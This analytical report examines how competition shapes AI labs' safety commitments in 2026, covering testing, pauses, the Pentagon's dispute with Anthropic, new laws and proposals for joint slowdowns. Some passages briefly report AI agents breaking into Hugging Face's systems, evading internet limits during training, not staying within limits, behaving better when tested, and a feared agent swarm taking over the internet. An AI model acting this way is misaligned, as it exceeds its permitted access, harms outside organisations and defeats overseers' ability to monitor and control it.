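The evidence about testing is more direct, although only unnamed sources cite competition as the cause of the shorter tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. A year earlier, The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that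 fell the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Automation could make up for some of the lost time. If testers have a 5 per cent chance each day of finding a particular flaw, they have a 79 per cent chance of finding it in a month but only a 30 per cent chance in a week. To reach 79 per cent in a week, automated tests would have to raise the daily chance to about 20 per cent. This might be realistic for known kinds of flaw, which a computer can check for thousands of times overnight, but it is less likely for flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

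### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

Competition still left labs some room for restraint in 2026, when several paused training or held back models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. It paused the training of its most capable models again in September, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

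Most of these decisions followed incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. Anthropic's models had also entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A lab in this position has self-interested reasons to stop, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI's own tests had found before the release that the model did not reliably stay within its limits. Even then, the earlier incidents had made it riskier to ignore such a result.

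The cost to OpenAI is hard to judge from outside. Its revenue grew quickly despite the August pause and reportedly stalled after it shelved the model, but its price cuts and accounting change also affected the figures. Nobody has shown how much of the stall was due to shelving the model.

Neither of Anthropic's two longest delays followed a reported accident. The company withheld Mythos from general release from February to June 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity during the delay, but it could still use the model internally and share it with partners.

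The second delay affected development, which is more unusual. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei denies that an incident, or a credible fear of one, prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

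Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. The number of flaws suggests that there was real work to do during the delay, and that Anthropic had been quite vulnerable while training earlier models.

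Anthropic's six-week pause is nearly as long as the median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace, six weeks would bring about 1.6 points of progress. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The loss could also grow, since Amodei said the company would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January.

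Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when the training begins. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

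Amodei announced a second restriction, which applies after training. For 14 days after it finishes a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for safety and security research. If a new model would have doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would lose about two weeks of progress at the old pace by waiting. But much research serves both purposes, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. For example, a better way to check whether a model has followed its instructions makes the model both safer and more useful.

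In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland says these steps go in the right direction but not far enough. He thinks researchers would need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Six weeks is very short by comparison, but it is still evidence against the strongest claim about competition, that no lab near the front can wait unless its rivals wait too.

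In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in the autumn it chose to delay its next model. The delay may protect the public as well as a promised one would have, but it gives rivals less reason to be careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm leads its competitors to slow down by committing to caution in advance. A rival can't count on a delay if it learns of one only after it has begun and doesn't know whether there will be another. It may even speed up to take advantage of the delay.

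### Rivals, revenue or a changed view of the risk

Competition is the best-supported explanation for why Anthropic ended its promise to pause. The company gives it as the reason, and both remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses also mention other developers. A lab that had only lost interest in safety would not need to promise to match careful rivals, although it might use competition as an excuse.

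A lab's desire for revenue is hard to separate from its fear of falling behind, because a lab that delays a model loses much of its revenue to competitors. The two motives can be distinguished when a safeguard would annoy customers even if they had no alternative. For example, Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve its biology filters, even though they block legitimate questions. It has kept this safeguard, which loses it some sales, but dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind competitors. This fits the fear of falling behind better than a simple desire for more revenue.

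Selling shares to the public could increase the pressure on Anthropic to hurry. The company warns in its prospectus that safety measures may cost revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But the founders keep most of the control through a special class of share, as Mowshowitz notes, so outside shareholders cannot easily force them to move faster. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause nine months before its shares began trading, though it already had private investors to satisfy.

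A changed view of the risk explains some of the smaller revisions. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was too low to justify the third level of safeguards. In May 2026 it made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons stricter by including weapons comparable to COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones. It also loosened the threshold, because a model now had to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, where before it had only to give significant help. The stricter change suggests that Anthropic was not simply trying to loosen its rules.

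This does not explain well why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because the company did not claim that its models had become less dangerous. Nine months later, Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Anthropic had changed its view of what pausing alone would achieve, and that view depends on its rivals. If every other developer of highly capable models could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic's policy would once again require it to do at least as well or stop.

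## How governments push commitments up and down

A lab that keeps a safety commitment can lose business to a rival that has none, and governments can make that loss larger or smaller. In 2026 the United States government excluded Anthropic from military work after the company insisted on two limits to the military's use of Claude. Meanwhile, the European Union and several American states were turning parts of the labs' voluntary frameworks into law.

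### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, accepted these terms for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

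In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records, too many for human staff to piece together, and have an AI turn them into a file on every citizen.

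On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

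### The sanctions

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched. He signed formal designations on 3 March under two laws.

The government's measures went much further than ending a contract. Anthropic estimated that if they all stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

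Government lawyers later defended a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that the designation being challenged there did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. But a cautious contractor might have dropped Claude before learning this.

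### How two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair hearing. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat. The day after he signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin permanently blocked the sanctions but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

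On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That act covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

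Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin gives a much milder account of what appear to be the same incidents. In that account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin also reports that Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

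The most important disagreement for safety commitments is over what provoked the sanctions. Lin attributed them to Anthropic's public criticism. If she is right, a lab could perhaps have kept the same limits and avoided sanctions by staying quiet about them. The appeals court attributed them to the company's refusal of a contract term. On that reading, the government may exclude a supplier because of the limit itself. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, writing that no company could keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

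The government's case is compatible with valuing safety. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A commander could lose soldiers if the software refused an order during a battle. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, but it could train restrictions into the model before delivery, and it does train Claude to refuse some requests. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one, but a weaker reason for a designation that also keeps contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude.

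The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, says the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

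The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those bans are much broader than the two Lin found at the centre of the dispute.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Days later, after public criticism, it added more explicit wording against deliberate surveillance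 of Americans.

The two companies' limits sound alike, but OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on existing rules. The Pentagon's requirement for human judgement over the use of force is largely its own policy, which it can rewrite. Anthropic wanted its limits to hold even if the rules changed. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so OpenAI's filters might give more protection in practice. A leaked memo attributed to Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the dispute, dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

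OpenAI's position may also be less secure than it looks. The appeals court's reasoning seems to apply to any supplier that can build restrictions into its product, so OpenAI could end up in the same situation if the Pentagon came to dislike its filters.

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not with Anthropic, to use their AI on classified systems.

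### Whether one company's refusal changes anything

A supplier has the most bargaining power when the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the military without limits on its use and 90 with them. If no other lab has a usable model, the military must choose between 90 and nothing, so it accepts the limits. If a rival offers a model without limits that is worth 80, Claude is still the better choice. But once the rival's model is worth 95, the military switches and can use that model for the purposes Anthropic wanted to prevent. A lab can therefore keep a limit only while the buyer values the lab's lead more than it values having the limit removed, which may not be long when the median lead lasts seven weeks.

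The more alternative suppliers a buyer has, the more likely it is that at least one will accept its terms. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of accepting, the buyer's chance of success is 50 per cent with one alternative and 99.6 per cent with eight.

The buyer may also punish one supplier to influence the others. In the example, replacing Claude with a rival worth 85 would leave the military 5 worse off. That could still be worthwhile if it discouraged even one other supplier from demanding limits that would leave the military 10 worse off. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment.

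A monopolist would not necessarily have been safer from government pressure. Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic if he could do without it and to compel it if he could not. The threat to compel would have been more credible if Claude had been irreplaceable. Having competitors may therefore have helped Anthropic refuse, because the Pentagon could get AI from them instead. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

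Having many customers also helped Anthropic. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, even as contractors became cautious. Anthropic's record share sale still went ahead in November. But Lin's court had blocked the broadest sanctions since March, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that it could have withstood them. A smaller lab that depended on government contracts might have had to give in.

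The case therefore supports both views of competition. Anthropic was able to keep its limits, but it could not impose them on the military. No public evidence shows that another company's model has since been used in the ways Anthropic refused to allow. To prevent such uses, the other suppliers would have had to refuse as well. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers had already signed. An agreement among the companies to refuse could also have raised antitrust problems.

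### Washington's case against slowing down

The federal government has also rejected a general slowdown. In September 2026, after Amodei and other lab leaders had called for a more careful pace, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had presented AI as a contest with foreign rivals, especially China, since at least July 2025, when it published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back.

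Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. If Chinese labs kept their pace during a six-week American pause, they would close about a fifth of their average seven-month gap, while a year-long pause would put them ahead. But Chinese labs that rely on distillation might slow down, because they would have fewer new models to copy.

The US government has not always put the contest with China first. The former officials pointed out that excluding Anthropic could cut the United States off from some of its best AI, including the Mythos model, which the Pentagon still wanted. Harris and Cho also cite reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later. The administration is evidently willing to restrict a leading American lab when it sees a security reason.

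The US government's opposition to a slowdown still affects what labs promise. A federal rule that applied to every lab would have addressed Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause, but labs now have little reason to expect such a rule soon.

### Turning promises into duties

A law that applies to all competitors can make precautions much cheaper. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a lab $50 million in staff and computing, plus $400 million in sales lost to rivals that release on time. If every rival has to do the same testing, the lab still pays the $50 million but keeps most of the $400 million. The savings depend on whether the law requires the expensive precautions or only the cheap ones.

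| Rule | Developers or models covered | Main duties | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk because training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Systems used only for military or national security purposes; research models not yet on the market |
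| California's SB 53 | Full duties for developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and incidents, protect whistleblowers | Minimum safeguards and compulsory outside audits |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same large developers as in California | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that are too dangerous |
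| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any legal penalty |

The European law comes closest to regulating the precautions themselves. A developer must reduce the risks it finds, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It calls for a written safety framework, a report on each model before release and, in many cases, outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the law still applies to it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

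California's law mainly requires a large developer to publish its danger thresholds and safeguards and to follow them. The developer chooses both itself, and it may weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore also have allowed Anthropic to replace its promise to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

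Making a company's own promises legally binding can encourage it to promise less, because each promise gives it another way to break the law. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's second, weaker framework is consistent with this concern, though a company may have good reasons to separate legal duties from ambitious goals. A minimum standard would reduce the incentive to promise less, because no competitor could go below the minimum.

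New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban, which brought the law close to California's. Illinois has gone further in another way, by requiring independent audits. An auditor can find out whether a lab ran the tests it described, which customers and rivals usually cannot. But an audit that only checks whether a lab followed its own framework does not improve a weak framework.

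If labs obey these laws, one that reports an embarrassing incident will no longer look worse than a competitor that had the same incident, because both must report it. The laws do much less for a lab that wants to delay a release by three months, because the American state laws don't make its rivals wait. They also would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, because California cannot set the terms on which the federal government buys AI, and the European Act excludes purely military systems.

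The White House accord covers some of the same ground but has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. An outside auditor could be useful if it had full access and published its findings. But a company that broke the accord would face no fine, and the accord doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it. It is therefore subject to the same competitive pressure as the labs' own frameworks, although breaking a promise made with the president might be more embarrassing.

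### Whether the rules protect large companies

Critics of AI regulation often object that large companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $50 billion. An established lab could support such rules to keep competitors out while claiming to care about safety.

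The thresholds in California and New York weaken this objection. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework, and its other duties apply only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training at that scale would cost about $170 million at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A company that can afford that can probably also afford the staff to write a few reports.

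The objection is stronger in Europe, where the Act has no revenue threshold and its computing threshold is ten times lower. At DeepSeek's efficiency, a training run of that size would cost about $17 million, so $5 million for compliance would add almost 30 per cent. If the final run is only a fifth of the developer's research computing, as it was at some Chinese labs, compliance would add about 6 per cent to the total computing bill. That is a burden for a small company, but chips and researchers are much larger obstacles to competing at the frontier.

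Exempting small developers carries its own risk, because a company with few customers can still train a dangerous model. As training methods improve, models trained with less computing than a fixed threshold can also become dangerous. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched with a tenth as many in about 27 months. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction makes smaller companies pay for compliance.

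## Can rivals slow down together?

A law binding every lab could slow them all, but the US government has shown little interest in passing one. The labs could instead agree to slow down together. Each might prefer this to a race but keep racing because it can't see what the others are doing, which game theorists call an assurance problem.

### Why labs that want to slow down may keep racing

Suppose two labs each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

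| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does better to hold back and get 10 than to race and get 8, because the unsafe system it would build by racing could also harm A. If A expects B to race, A does better to race and get 4 than to hold back and get nothing. If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *p*, holding back is worth *10p* to A and racing is worth *8p + 4(1 − p)*, so A should hold back only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

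In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing alone than by joint restraint. If the 8s in the table were 12s, each lab would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 4 instead of 10. Proof that B had stopped would not help, because A's best outcome is to race after B has stopped. Joint restraint would require an expected penalty for cheating of more than 2. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the penalty itself would have to exceed 4.

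Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab does better by continuing, even if its rivals stop. The labs' leaders often talk as if they faced only an assurance problem, in which each lab would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would talk the same way, because it gains when its rivals stop. A lab's willingness to let outsiders check whether it is holding back is better evidence, because a lab that wants joint restraint benefits from showing its rivals that it has slowed down, while a lab that plans to cheat does not.

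The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. If a lab has four rivals and its doubts about each are independent, it must be just over 90 per cent sure of each one to be two-thirds confident that all four will slow down.

### The proposals of 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. Labs would give it their new models 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis had already briefed the Trump administration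 and other lab leaders, and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Such a body would provide some assurance, because one organisation would see every member's new models. But a check 30 days before launch would miss a model that a lab used only for its own research.

Two weeks later, 1,134 employees of the leading labs, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). By the next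 day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter but wrote only that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown straight away. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

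Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers now want to study. He compares it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work with resident government supervisors in a similar way.
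2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

The limits in the second step could cover the computing power labs use for training, how they carry out training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

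Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would leave most of the competition unchanged, since labs could keep using their best models to build better ones. Hassabis endorsed a variation of the plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

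Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call for a slowdown. He argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He also distinguished between giving up on better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. A lab can hold back a model until it is safe without its rivals' agreement, but it may lose sales to a rival whose customers are not the people at risk.

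Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company set everyone's pace. A slowdown that preserved the labs' current ranking would benefit the leader most. That advantage is a reason to have someone other than the labs set the pace, not a reason to reject a slowdown.

### What the labs had done by December

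Of the three steps, the labs had made the most progress on the evaluators. Outsiders had previously tested finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Much of the danger depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone doesn't show.

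Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture was an awkward choice because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against letting companies assess labs they do other significant business with.

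METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's research speed, has much deeper access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic planned three levels of access:

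| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined questions | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | Anything, apart from redactions they can dispute publicly | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can | Same as the second level | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove specific details. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. The labs' concern about trade secrets is plausible, but a lab that wanted to avoid scrutiny might also seek that control.

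OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He thinks they may satisfy the White House accord, a weaker commitment that OpenAI signed after Altman's promise. The agreements are a partial success for Anthropic's "race to the top". Amodei tries to encourage this race by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

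The second step had produced no joint limit on the pace of development. In his follow-up essay on 30 November, Amodei instead outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as well as a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had acted alone in the steps it had taken towards these aims, including delaying its next model.

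### What outsiders could check

Evaluators can already find differences between what a lab knows and what it tells the public. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI might already have more than doubled the pace of its research, but in the public version it put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

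To verify that labs had slowed down, evaluators would have to examine more than the models. They could compare the computing power a lab reports with its records, confirm when a training run began, look for undeclared internal models, and interview staff. They would find it much harder to tell whether a small experiment had produced a new method, or whether work described as safety research was making models more capable.

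Limiting computing power alone would slow AI progress but not stop it, because training methods would keep improving. Amodei wants roughly this kind of slowdown, but the remaining progress would depend on research that is harder to monitor than computing power.

Fast checks are useful even if they carry no penalty. In the first table, a lab that holds back alone gets nothing. Suppose evaluators reported a rival's cheating soon enough for the lab to start again and get a payoff of 3. Holding back would then make sense if the lab were at least one-third confident that its rival would do the same, down from two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same reports would not be enough, because someone would also have to punish the cheat.

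Rivals also need to believe the reports. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing the other's secrets. Neither lab has announced such an arrangement. METR would need similar access to both companies, and each would have to trust METR's findings even when it couldn't share the evidence.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that labs make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute in public. For a slowdown, a claim such as "no training run above this size took place before January" would be more useful than a general statement that the lab was being careful. Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or staff, or if labs ignore their findings. Labs also choose their own evaluators, and the arrangement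 is voluntary.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

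How a court classifies an agreement could decide the case. Holland & Knight think a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a plain limit on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that would not solve the assurance problem.

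Some lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe ultimately increases output. He also thinks the law would protect such an agreement as an ancillary restraint, a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs harmed their own case by talking about slowing down instead of announcing joint safety protocols and treating slower releases as a consequence.

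European Union law bans agreements that limit production or technical development. It allows an exception if the agreement brings improvements that consumers share in, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI labs that agreed to slow down would be holding back a possible danger rather than a protection, as the carmakers did. But the case shows that rivals can break the law by agreeing on how fast to improve a product, even if they don't discuss its price.

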